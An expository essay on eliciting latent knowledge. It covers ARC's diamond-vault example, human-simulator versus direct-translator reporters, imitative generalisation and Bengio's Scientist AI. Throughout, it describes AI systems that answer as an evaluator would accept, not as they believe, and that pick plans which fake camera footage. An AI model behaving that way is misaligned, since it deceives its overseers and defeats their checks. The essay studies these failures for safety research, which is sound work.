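# Eliciting what an AI knows: human-comprehensible and true world models in reporter design

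## World models, reporters and the two ways a reporter can answer

Eliciting latent knowledge is the AI safety research problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that the people asking cannot check. Those facts are called "latent" because the questioner does not observe them directly, though the AI may have worked them out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced the problem under this name in December 2021. Its announcement described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

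A world model is an internal representation of what states the world can be in, how those states change, and what an observer would see in each. People have one, and a neural network that learns only to predict may acquire one too, though it need not resemble the human one. A question-answering component built on top of such a network can use either a simpler model that people understand or the network's own model, which may be far more accurate and far stranger.

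Good predictions do not prove that a network has a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, but it would be unhelpful to say that the table models the game. They say a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can turn its internal state into a simplified picture of the world. The world model counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not get that picture from the raw input. This definition requires the network to represent states but not how they change, so it is less demanding than the definition above. The scenario that follows assumes a predictor that meets both definitions.

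### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a toy case. A diamond sits in a vault, and its owner can watch the room through a camera. The vault has so many sensors and actuators that the owner does not know how to operate them all against a clever thief, so an AI operates them instead. The AI's main component, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs through many action sequences, a model of human judgment scores the forecast footage, and the vault carries out the sequence that scores best.

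But some sequences produce footage that looks good even though the diamond is gone. The vault might swap in a fake, or let a thief put a screen in front of the camera. A powerful enough search will find such plans if they exist, because it looks only for footage that people like. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues don't object to adding them. But they don't want to rely on them, because the approach may fail against sophisticated plans, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is already in a bad position.

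We can also look for the missing fact in the predictor's computation. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond *because* a thief has put up a screen, something in its computation must reflect the screen. This is the sense in which the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they give informal signs of it, including that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact and that the predictor achieves a lower loss (training error) because of it. They also keep to questions that leave little room for quibbling, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The owner can understand the answer without understanding how the theft worked.

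So they attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. To train it, they need questions with known answers. They can get these from easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone who watches the footage can tell what happened. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only clumsily. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in all these cases will still answer honestly when no human could tell what happened.

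### Two reporters that agree in training

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to do. To describe the options, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of facts joined by arrows. Each fact is a node that can take several values ("is there a screen in front of the lens?"), and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together these numbers determine the probability of every complete state of affairs. Drawing a random state is easy, since one can start with the nodes that have no incoming arrows and follow the arrows from there. It is harder to start from some footage and work out which combinations of hidden facts would explain it and how probable each is,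 which is called inference.

Christiano and colleagues admit that a real network is unlikely to be a tidy Bayes net, but they use the assumption to look for counterexamples. A predictor could reason this way about some parts of the world some of the time, and a training method that fails in this simple case can't be said to work for every predictor.

The predictor's net and the human's net have different nodes. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, with values for what occupies that point, while the human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". A simple procedure can translate from the predictor's nodes to the human's by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the human's values covers its coordinates. A reporter that does this for every relevant human node,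 and then answers from the result, is a *direct translator*.

The other reporter, a *human simulator*, ignores nearly everything in the predictor's net except the footage (including the forecast part) and the action sequence. It fills in the human's nodes with what a person would conclude from these, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what the predictor's own model implies.

On clean training data, where every label is correct, the two reporters give the same answers. Each label records the conclusion a human drew from watching the footage, so a reporter that reproduces human conclusions reproduces the label. That conclusion was also true, and the predictor's model contains the truth in these easy cases, so a reporter that translates the predictor's model reproduces the label too. Both reporters therefore have the same loss. Gradient descent adjusts a network step by step to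 reduce its loss, so the labels don't determine which reporter it produces. That depends on other factors, such as which reporter is simpler to encode.

Any finite set of labels fits endless silly rules. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it outputs "banana". They set such cases aside because ordinary regularisation (training techniques that discourage needless complication) would probably deal with them. The human simulator is a more serious problem because it is a natural rule that describes how the labels were produced.

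Labelling errors make the problem worse. If the human labeller gets even one case wrong, the human simulator copies the mistake and achieves a lower loss than the direct translator, which is penalised for answering correctly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally under all the conditions they consider is dishonest. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator because the evaluator need not be human.

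The vault's camera represents any limited view of the facts. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the same two terms to language models, on the hypothesis that a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs fit whatever the evaluator can currently observe.

### The same contrast in symbols

A notation that Christiano used in 2021 makes the difference exact. Write the human's world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O). Here

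- S is the set of trajectories, each a complete history of events as the human conceives them;
- P is a probability distribution over S, which covers both how things are likely to start out and how they are likely to develop;
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos;
- O is a function from S to Ω that gives, for each trajectory, what one would observe if it happened.

The AI's world model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), where S′, P′ and O′ are the AI's own trajectories, probabilities and observation function. Ω has no prime because both models are about the same videos. We use s for a single trajectory in S, s′ for one in S′, and ω for a particular observation.

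Two more functions complete the set. Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over human trajectories, and returns the answer in plain language. The correspondence c takes each trajectory s′ in the AI's model to a trajectory in the human's, so that a history in which certain particles are in certain places becomes a history in which the diamond is in the robber's bag. The human simulator then computes

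HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

and the direct translator computes

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The bar means "given that". In the first formula, the reporter takes the human's probabilities, discards every trajectory that would not have produced ω, rescales the rest to sum to one, and answers. In the second, the discarding and rescaling happen in the AI's model, and c then maps the result to human trajectories. The probability of a human trajectory s is the total probability of all the AI trajectories that c maps to s.

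The human simulator also amounts to an indirect map from the AI's model to the human's. It sends s′ to the observation O′(s′), and then to what a human would infer from that observation, P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)). This loses everything about s′ that doesn't show up in the video. Suppose S′ contains one trajectory with a real diamond and another with a fake that looks identical on camera. The correspondence c distinguishes them, but the indirect map sends both to the same distribution, which puts most of its probability on "real diamond".

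This does not explain where c comes from. Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise way to specify the translating functions, or even to say why they should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because each somehow corresponds to reality, so one could translate from the predictor's model to reality and then to the human's model.

To give a fully specified example, they describe a world that runs on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain changes in these counts by objects of various types, such as a five-cell object that drifts diagonally. In this world, the direct translator is a short program that looks up the cell pattern for the object in the question and adds up the probability of every cell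 history with that pattern in the right place at the right time. The human simulator extracts the counts from each cell history, infers objects from them as a human would, and averages the results.

### A worked example

Suppose the human model of the vault has three relevant states, with illustrative probabilities. The diamond is safe (0.95), a thief has openly taken it and left an empty pedestal in view (0.049), or a thief has taken it and hidden the theft with a faked picture (0.001). The vault's AI proposes a long sequence of actuator commands. The human can read the commands but can't understand them, so these probabilities don't change. The forecast footage then shows the diamond on its pedestal.

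That footage is certain if the diamond is safe, certain if the picture is a fake, and impossible after an open theft. The human's probability that the diamond is safe therefore becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001) ≈ 0.999.

The footage has ruled out open theft, but it leaves the odds of "safe" against "faked" unchanged at 950 to 1, because both states would produce exactly the same picture.

The predictor's model represents what the commands actually do. Suppose it gives probability 0.98 to trajectories in which the commands slide a screen in front of the lens and a thief steals the diamond, and 0.02 to trajectories in which the screen goes up but the theft fails. Both produce the same footage, so the footage doesn't change these probabilities either. The correspondence c maps the first group to "stolen behind a faked picture" and the second to "safe".

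Now ask how likely it is that the diamond is safe. The human simulator gives 0.999 and the direct translator gives 0.02.

The gap comes entirely from the plan, not the video. The human simulator's answer of 0.999 is the correct conclusion from the human's starting probabilities and the evidence the human can use, so a more attentive human would arrive at the same figure. Friedl and colleagues describe a similar case in which a drone streams its laser-ranging data to both the human and the AI. The human has all the same observations as the AI but still can't tell the shape of anything, because people can't read the data.

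The difference matters most when the search procedure uses the reporter's answers to choose a plan. Suppose the search compares the faking plan with a decent plan that protects the diamond 97% of the time and ends in an open theft the other 3%. Averaged over the footage that the predictor expects, the human simulator rates the decent plan at about 0.97 (0.97 × 0.999) and the faking plan at 0.999, so the search picks the faking plan. The direct translator rates them at 0.97 and 0.02, so the search picks the decent plan. The human's estimate that pictures are faked one time in a thousand may be sensible for ordinary plans, but not for plans selected because their footage looks good.

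### Honest answers from a mistaken model

The direct translator's 0.02 is the predictor's estimate, which can be wrong. If the supposed thief was a maintenance engineer and the diamond never left the room, then the direct translator accurately reported a wrong estimate, and the human simulator was right by luck.

It helps to keep two models apart here. The learned model is whatever the predictor acquired in training. The true model is an idealisation in which the learned model matches how the world works. Friedl and colleagues build this distinction into their mathematics with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for decisions and payoffs. One diagram records the actual structure of the environment and another records the agent's beliefs about it. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the thing asked about. It is *honest* if it gives the value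 that is most probable according to the agent's own beliefs. They prove that in suitable environments the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and well enough placed to know. Short of that, honesty is all that a reporter can promise. (The proof also assumes that agent and environment share one set of variables, which brackets the case of ontology mismatch, where the two models divide the world into different basic things.)

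A learned model can predict well and still differ greatly from the true one, at least in small systems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on planetary orbits, and it forecast trajectories accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. To test which world model it leaned towards, they examined how it extrapolated from a small amount of information, particularly the forces it predicted. When they searched for a formula to fit those forces, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), adds that this happened with a transformer the size of GPT-2 (an early language model, very small by current standards) and as many as 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason for the failure remained unclear. The result shows that accurate forecasts are poor evidence of a true underlying model,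 though one small network in one domain doesn't settle what larger systems learn.

### Two kinds of extrapolation

"Will it hold up in new conditions?" can therefore mean two things, and arguments about reporters go wrong when they confuse them. The question can be about whether the predictor's forecasts stay accurate when conditions differ from those in training, or about whether the reporter's answers still convey what the predictor's model contains in cases that no human could have labelled.

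The predictor and the reporter can fail independently. In the vault example, the predictor forecasts the camera footage perfectly, but the human simulator's answer is still badly wrong. A direct translator can also give false answers when the predictor is applied to situations it models poorly, because the translator faithfully reports the predictor's errors.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate prediction with an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The wind gauge jams and permanently shows "no wind". A robustly capable system, meaning one that acts optimally under any such shift, stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other readings. To illustrate answers, they imagine an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels supplied by an engineer. Every label in training is right. The AI may have learned to recognise correct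 code, or to recognise code that the engineer would approve, and its judgements will reveal which only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

An agent can have an excellent model of the world and use it to work out what the evaluator will accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that this remains possible even when the evaluator never errs during training, as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training conditions and the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which is robustly capable in an environment must have learned the environment's true causal dynamics. Dependable extrapolation would therefore bring the learned model close to the true one. But the result takes the agent's objective as given, and the labels don't determine that objective.

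The theorem shows that such a method may produce the evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It also doesn't apply to methods that favor some well-performing agents over others, for instance by examining the computation inside the network as well as its answers.

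## The case for a world model that humans can understand

One way to favour some well-performing systems over others is to change the prior, which is what a system treats as plausible before it sees any data. A neural network's prior is implicit in its architecture and training procedure, which make some of the functions that fit the training data much easier to reach than others. In 2020 Paul Christiano argued that this is the wrong prior, that using it is dangerous as well as wasteful, and that people should try to replace it with their own. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reconstructs the proposal and the objections to it.

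### What is wrong with a network's own prior

Depending on the details of training, a network may end up with the function that has the smallest weights, or the one that gradient descent reaches most easily. Neither is much like what a sensible person would believe after studying the same data. This matters little where data are plentiful, because the data determine the answer, but it matters a lot in new conditions. Two hypotheses can agree on every training example and disagree about everything else, so which one the network learns depends on the prior.

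The choice between a direct translator and a human simulator is one such case. Christiano thought the human simulator might well be the simpler of the two because it deals only with things people can check. If so, training that leans towards simple functions would produce it. He also thought that a bad prior would handicap an AI that looks after people's interests more than one whose goal concerns only things that are easy to check, because only the first needs good answers to the hard questions.

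He also worries that, when data is limited, the best hypothesis available to a very flexible learner may be a roundabout one. Such learners resemble a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable way of predicting. Formally, P is universal if for every computable prior Q there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for all x. With enough data, such a learner does about as well as any rival, but with limited data the constant matters.

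Suppose hypotheses are random strings of bits in a clumsy programming language that requires every bit to be repeated ten times. An explanation that takes 100 bits in a sensible language takes 1,000 in this one, so a random draw produces it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose an interpreter for the sensible language can be written in the clumsy one in 300 bits. The interpreter and the explanation together take 400 bits, so a random draw produces them with probability 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is 2⁶⁰⁰ times higher. A learner that favors more probable hypotheses will therefore first learn the interpreter, which acts as a better prior, and then use it to predict.

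Christiano feared that the better prior might be an agent, a process that reasons about which hypotheses make sense and has goals of its own. Many different goals would give it a reason to predict well during training, but most of those goals would not give it a reason to continue once nobody could check. He did not claim to know how serious this problem is in practice. He proposed giving the system a good enough prior at the outset that it could not pick up a better one later.

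### Imitative generalisation

Suppose a person has a set of past cases, each a question x with its correct answer y, and wants to answer a set of new cases. If both sets are small, the person can study the past cases and answer the new ones without machine learning. If there are many new cases but few past ones, the person can answer a random sample of the new cases, and a network can learn to imitate those answers on the rest. The problem becomes difficult when there are too many past cases for anyone to study.

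Christiano's idea was to have a computer search for the notes that such a person would have ended up with. Call the notes z. They might hold a few forecasting models, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, described a simplified version under the name imitative generalisation. It goes like this:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate notes are in themselves. A model learns to imitate these judgements, which gives log P_H(z), where P_H stands for human judgement.
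2. People take a candidate z as given, look at one past case, and judge how probable the recorded answer is. A second model learns to imitate them, which gives log P_H(y | x, z).
3. A search looks for the z that maximises log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the past cases. As the search reaches new kinds of z, people supply fresh judgements about them.
4. People receive the winning notes, z*, and use them to answer a random sample of the new cases. A final model learns to imitate these answers and deals with the rest.

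The expression in the third step is Bayes' rule in logarithms. If the cases are independent, the probability of z given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of each recorded answer given z, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. So z* is the set of notes that a person would find most probable after reading everything, although no person ever has to reason about more than one case at a time. (Christiano wanted z to describe a whole spread of hypotheses, such as "this quantity lies somewhere between 2 and 3". The first term then becomes a penalty for departing from the prior.)

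The networks only have to imitate people on cases like the ones they trained on. People use z* to take the risky step of generalizing from old conditions to new ones.

The networks still carry some risk. A final model might train on N human answers, give 10N answers in use, and have a 1/(10N) chance of producing a disastrous answer at random each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano treats such rare failures as a separate problem. He argues that without z*, people couldn't even have recognised a bad answer.

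In the vault, z would be an account of what the actuators do. The human simulator was wrong about the diamond because the human it imitated couldn't understand the commands. A human who has learned from z* that this sequence slides a screen in front of the lens will assign the same low probability as the predictor does to the diamond still being there, and a reporter that imitates that human is harmless. The method tries to teach people what the predictor has learned, so that nobody has to translate it for them afterwards.

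### Huskies on snow

Barnes's example is a classifier for dog breeds. The people labelling the photos know what dogs are but not what a husky is. In the training photos every husky stands on snow, but in the new photos some stand on grass. One hypothesis is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Even someone who had never seen a husky would find the second hypothesis silly, but it fits the training photos and may be easier for a network to learn.

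Some illustrative numbers show how the prior decides the matter. Suppose there are 20 training photos, half of them huskies. A person using the snow rule gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99 each time, because white pixels are easy to see. A person using the wolf description gives it 0.95, because fluffiness is a matter of degree. Say the network's implicit prior gives the snow rule 0.01 and the wolf description 0.001, while people give the snow rule 0.00001 and the wolf description 0.01. In natural logarithms:

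| | Wolf description | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the 20 photos | −1.03 | −0.20 |
| Network's prior | −6.91 | −4.61 |
| Total with network's prior | −7.93 | −4.81 |
| Human prior | −4.61 | −11.51 |
| Total with human prior | −5.63 | −11.71 |

The snow rule is favored by about 23 to 1 with the network's prior, but the wolf description is favored by about 440 to 1 with the human prior. A person using the wolf description will call a husky on grass a husky with probability 0.95, compared with 0.01 under the snow rule.

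Enough data can still outweigh the human prior. In the same example, the snow rule fits each photo slightly better, and by the 168th photo this accumulated advantage makes it the leading hypothesis again. The proposal's defence is that the search can improve z. If it adds pointed ears and a curled tail to the description, so that people recognise huskies with probability 0.99, the two hypotheses fit equally well and the human prior keeps the good one ahead however many photos arrive. So the human prior protects against a bad hypothesis only if the search can also find a good one that fits about as well.

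Barnes pointed out that the example is artificial, since in practice one would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds. The method is for subjects that have no guide and whose patterns are too complicated for people to spot.

### Scientist AI

Imitative generalisation leaves the form of z open. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, states hidden facts in natural language from the start. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe the aim as understanding without any preference about how the world unfolds. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), gives a reason to expect that people could follow the system's theories. The system would favour theories that are compact, predict well and need little computation, and in science such theories tend to be causal accounts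 in mathematics or ordinary language.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of Scientist AI. Every sentence that makes a definite claim about the world, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", names a variable that is either true or false. The central network takes a sentence y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. An ordinary language model also produces probabilities, but they are for which words come next, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains. Because Scientist AI's network answers questions directly in human terms, it serves as both predictor and reporter.

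Its training target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by conditioning a prior on a fixed body of data. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. In Christiano's scheme, people's own judgements supply the prior instead.

Most text is an unreliable record of facts, so the designers want to relabel it first. They would label direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as "communication acts", which record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true.

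On its own, this would teach the network only what people say. So whenever a source asserts X, the system must also consider "X is true" as a possible cause of the assertion. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes the relevant hidden statements, and the main network assigns them probabilities. The network can answer a question immediately or average over several sets of these statements, which is slower but should give more coherent answers.

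A small calculation shows what the relabelling could achieve. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a certain compound lowers blood pressure. The manufacturer's brochures assert it nine times out of ten whether or not it is true. Ten more brochures don't change the 0.3, though the probability that the next brochure will assert it is 0.9. Then three independent laboratories report the effect, each of a kind that would report it with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if not. The probability that the claim is true rises to

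(0.3 × 0.8³) / (0.3 × 0.8³ + 0.7 × 0.2³) ≈ 0.96.

The system has separate wordings for the questions "Is X true?" and "Would someone say X?", which have different answers. If all goes well, it answers the first as a direct translator would and the second as a human simulator would.

So far the support for this is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the July paper as a mathematical framework, and the paper contains definitions, proofs and plausibility arguments but no results from a trained Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling must accomplish but give no finished algorithm for it. They also assume that facts about the world will dominate the explanations the system finds, and that its sentences will have their intended meanings. Both assumptions are central and still need to be tested on a real system.

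Their main accuracy result is that, with enough training, it becomes vanishingly rare for the network to be confident about a question when the ideal posterior is not. At a tolerance of 0.1, for example, one kind of failure is a question to which the network gives a probability above 0.95 while the posterior gives one below 0.9. But the proof assumes that the network converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask in use. The result follows almost immediately from that assumption, because in any such failure the two probabilities differ by more than 0.05. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether training on checkable questions brings convergence on uncheckable ones, which is what the owner of the vault wanted to know.

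The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the system will report what it knows. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio grants that the system may answer "unknown" about something it has in fact worked out. He thinks this is enough for safety, because a cautious operator can refuse any action unless the system is confident that the probability of harm is below some threshold. That is a fair point about safety, but a system that answered "unknown" to everything would also meet the standard, so the result doesn't show that anyone will learn much from asking.

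### Who can judge a very large explanation?

To match a large network, z might need to hold perhaps a library's worth of information, more than anyone could read. Christiano hoped to address this with two schemes for extending human judgement. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes them to AI assistants. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them.

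This seems workable for *using* z. Someone labelling a photo needs only the passages about similar dogs, and a debater can cite them. Judging how plausible z is as a whole looks much harder. If z is a list of statements, its prior probability is the probability that all of them are true. For a thousand independent statements, each 99% certain, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and one statement that is certainly false makes it zero. Real statements are not independent, so the probability also depends on how they relate to one another, and people can think through only a few at a time.

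In 2022 Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger examined whether judgements about small groups of statements could determine a judgement about the whole set. In general they can't, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows why with a four-sided die. Suppose the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three, because both cases require a roll of 1. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", any two are still true together with probability 1/4, but all three never are. Someone who can only check pairs therefore can't tell a consistent z from a contradictory one, and a dishonest debater could exploit this. Similar examples defeat checks on larger groups.

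Sorting the statements into separate topics doesn't help either. Irving imagined a text-generating model that starts from a sentence about huskies looking like wolves and changes it in tiny steps until it becomes a sentence about ripe tomatoes being red. Bowman and colleagues produced rougher sequences like this with an earlier sentence model. Neighbouring sentences make almost the same claim and the first and last are unrelated, but there is no point where one topic stops and the next begins.

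Barnes's partial reply was that people need only say whether a change to z makes it more or less plausible, not how plausible it is overall. This makes the task easier, but the effect of changing one statement can still depend on thousands of others. She answered the complaint that people are bad at assigning priors by saying that no better source exists than people with the best available help, and that if they come to think a network's prior is better than theirs, they can adopt it. We would then know whose prior to use, but not how to work it out for a library. Irving and Shah hoped that every misleading argument of the pairs-of-statements kind would have a short rebuttal, or that researchers could learn enough about the failures to allow a safety margin, but there is no proof of either.

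### When the explanation is itself a network

About a year after proposing the scheme, Christiano stopped picturing z as a huge text that another network would produce on demand. He had come to think z would need something like the structure of the ordinary network it was competing with. Irving guessed in 2022 that z would probably end up as a set of network weights. Weights would let z hold enough knowledge, but people can't read them.

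Barnes proposes letting z be a network together with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People then judge how plausible the network and the notes are as a package. A false note could fit the training data perfectly. For example, if the notes describe the snow detector as a husky detector, the network still classifies every training photo correctly. But someone who inspects the connections will see that this "husky detector" takes no input from ears, tail or coat, and will judge the package less plausible.

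People need to understand less under this arrangement. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photos. If z were only text, it would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by calculating with individual pixels. If z includes labelled circuits for floppy ears and fluffy coats, the person can use them to reason about which dog is which without knowing how the circuits work. A human-comprehensible model in this sense may contain many parts whose workings nobody understands, as long as people understand what the parts stand for and how they bear on the answer.

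Reading a network's own model depends on the network having parts that stand for something people have words for, and the best explanation of the data may not use human concepts. Barnes saw a resemblance between imitative generalisation and "microscope AI", Chris Olah's proposal to train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge without running the network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if z has to be a set of weights, imitative generalisation may reduce to a version of microscope AI. People would then still have to learn to read a network's own model, and the main remaining advantage of Christiano's method would be that the search could favour networks that are easier to read.

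### Whether the explanation does the work

A less demanding scheme would reward an AI for correct predictions and penalise it for explanations that sound suspicious. But those explanations may have nothing to do with how the AI makes its predictions, so they don't reliably show how it will behave in new conditions. Imitative generalisation does better here because a candidate z scores well only if people who rely on it get the past cases right, so a z that helps them will score higher than one that only sounds good. However, nothing guarantees that the final model, which learns to give the answers that people with z* would give, reaches them by the same reasoning. It might in principle pursue a different goal and imitate people only while doing so served that goal.

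Scientist AI has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues feed the Explainer's statements into the prediction and penalise incoherent probabilities in training, so an uninformative explanation should make predictions less accurate. They still concede that eliciting latent knowledge is "not fully resolved". The network may represent things that never appear in its statements, and a hidden process could in principle give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

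Their reply is that serious harm would take many distortions that all fit together, and that networks with such a pattern are extremely rare. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that makes 100 critical judgements for each of 100 users. If one network in a hundred makes any particular error, they calculate that the chance of a network making all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They acknowledge that this treats the errors as independent and is meant only to give a sense of scale. A hidden process of the kind in question would make the errors dependent, so the figure is no evidence against it. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence, but it does assume that dangerous networks are rare among those with similar losses and that training doesn't concentrate on them, and nobody can yet measure either.

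Bengio has a more basic worry, which he raised when asked what part of the programme might prove hardest. The meanings of the hidden statements could drift, and he said he couldn't completely rule this out. The paper argues against drift on the grounds that a statement like "X is true" has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the claims of many different sources, and that a wrong meaning would be hard to fit to them all. This does seem to exclude arbitrary meanings, but it is less clear that it excludes "a well-informed person would conclude X". That reading also fits paraphrases and translations, and it explains what people write rather well, since people write what they have concluded. The two readings differ where the data contain direct measurements that overturned what informed people had believed. Whether the second reading is excluded therefore depends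 largely on how many such measurements there are and how far what is learned from them generalises.

### What comprehensibility costs

Christiano counted accuracy among the main weaknesses of his own proposal. In its basic form, it yields forecasts that are human-level only in a restrictive sense, and worse than those of someone who had spent years practising on the data. Searching for z* may also be much harder than training a network on the same cases. To be competitive, the method would have to be only slightly harder. Barnes added that workers who look for features they can put into words may do worse than unconscious pattern recognition. She said in an interview that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work, though she considered it a promising direction for research.

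Proponents reply that a world model humans can understand could still support performance beyond human level. A person who can consult Wikipedia for a few hours before every answer will do better than any unaided person, while still reasoning in a recognisably human way. With a good enough z and enough AI assistance, people might improve far more and still reason this way.

Bengio and colleagues claim that their design loses nothing in principle. Relabelling adds information to the training text and removes none. One can also construct a statement that is true exactly when the text continues with a particular word, and the probabilities of such statements reproduce those of an ordinary language model. They call this an engineering requirement they have not yet verified. Even if it holds, it shows only that sentences can express the network's predictions, and the case for comprehensibility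 depends on their expressing the reasons behind them. If the network's instant answers are more accurate than those it can explain, operators will have to choose between them.

Irving, commenting on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, doubted that anyone could convey a network's statistical knowledge to people without simplifying it. He saw two ways to stay safe in that case. Either the simplified version is so good that what it leaves out falls within the safety margin, or something like eliciting latent knowledge succeeds and people can restrict the AI to acting on the part of its knowledge they understand.

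## The case for reading the model the AI actually learned

The predictor may use facts that a human-comprehensible model leaves out. A plan that depends on those facts will then look harmless to anyone who reasons within the human-comprehensible model, however carefully they do so. This is the basic argument for a reporter that reads the model the predictor learned.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a short commentary on the problem, puts the argument in terms of ability. Suppose we train an AI only on questions that people can answer, with no predictor attached. Even if every label is right and the AI has no tendency to tell people what they want to hear, it will learn to reason about as well as they do, because nothing in its training requires more. A predictor has no such ceiling. The footage shows whether its forecast was right, and nobody has to understand why. So a reporter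 that works out answers for itself won't be able to handle the hard questions, and one that draws on the predictor might. (Ability isn't the whole problem, though, since an evaluation simulator can be highly capable and still dishonest.)

### Three ways to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after trying to avoid it. They imagine a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which it would fail. The predictor has to be possible but needn't be likely. They set the standard this high because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could fail with little warning soon after AI passes that level. Their counterexamples therefore show what training could produce, but not how often it would.

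So far, the labels record only what people can work out from the footage. The builder first suggests that a trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the case. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that somebody could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks three at random will miss it 97% of the time. The operator's label still records the tampering, so training now penalises a reporter that simulates the observer.

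But it doesn't penalise a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer who checks all hundred. The operator's plan came from ideas people already have, so someone who reasoned well enough with the human model could work it out. The reporter can't reason perfectly, since an operator could, for example, encrypt a message that would take an observer impossibly long to decode, but it doesn't need to. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage after a hack, it must have identified the vulnerability, and a reporter making its best effort within the human model can identify it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. Either way, the direct translator fits the labels no better than this reporter does.

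Now suppose the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no human knows, which is that certain innocent-looking conditions corrupt a computer's memory. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the thorough human simulator doesn't, because no amount of reasoning within the human model will produce a fact that isn't in it. The operator's labels wouldn't have helped either, because an operator who triggered the effect by chance would be as surprised as the people watching.

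The obvious remedy is to teach people about transistors. People can extend their model of the world by reading, arguing and experimenting, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". Since people could not keep up on their own, the builder gives them AI assistants trained by something like debate or amplification. Christiano and colleagues suspect that these schemes have their own problems but assume here that the assistants are capable and honest. An operator can then learn the transistor effect, use it to tamper with the camera and label the result. A reporter limited to the old human model will get that case wrong.

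How much people can learn this way depends on how much computation it takes. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that is *competitive*, meaning it takes only a little more computation than training the same AI without the safety method. The resulting AI must also run about as fast and predict about as well. Ideally the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the AI itself needs. Their reason is partly economic. If systems that choose plans nobody understands work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them even if others refuse, and a safe version at several times the price may not stop them. The argument depends heavily on this requirement. If companies and governments could reliably hold one another back, science would have longer to catch up.

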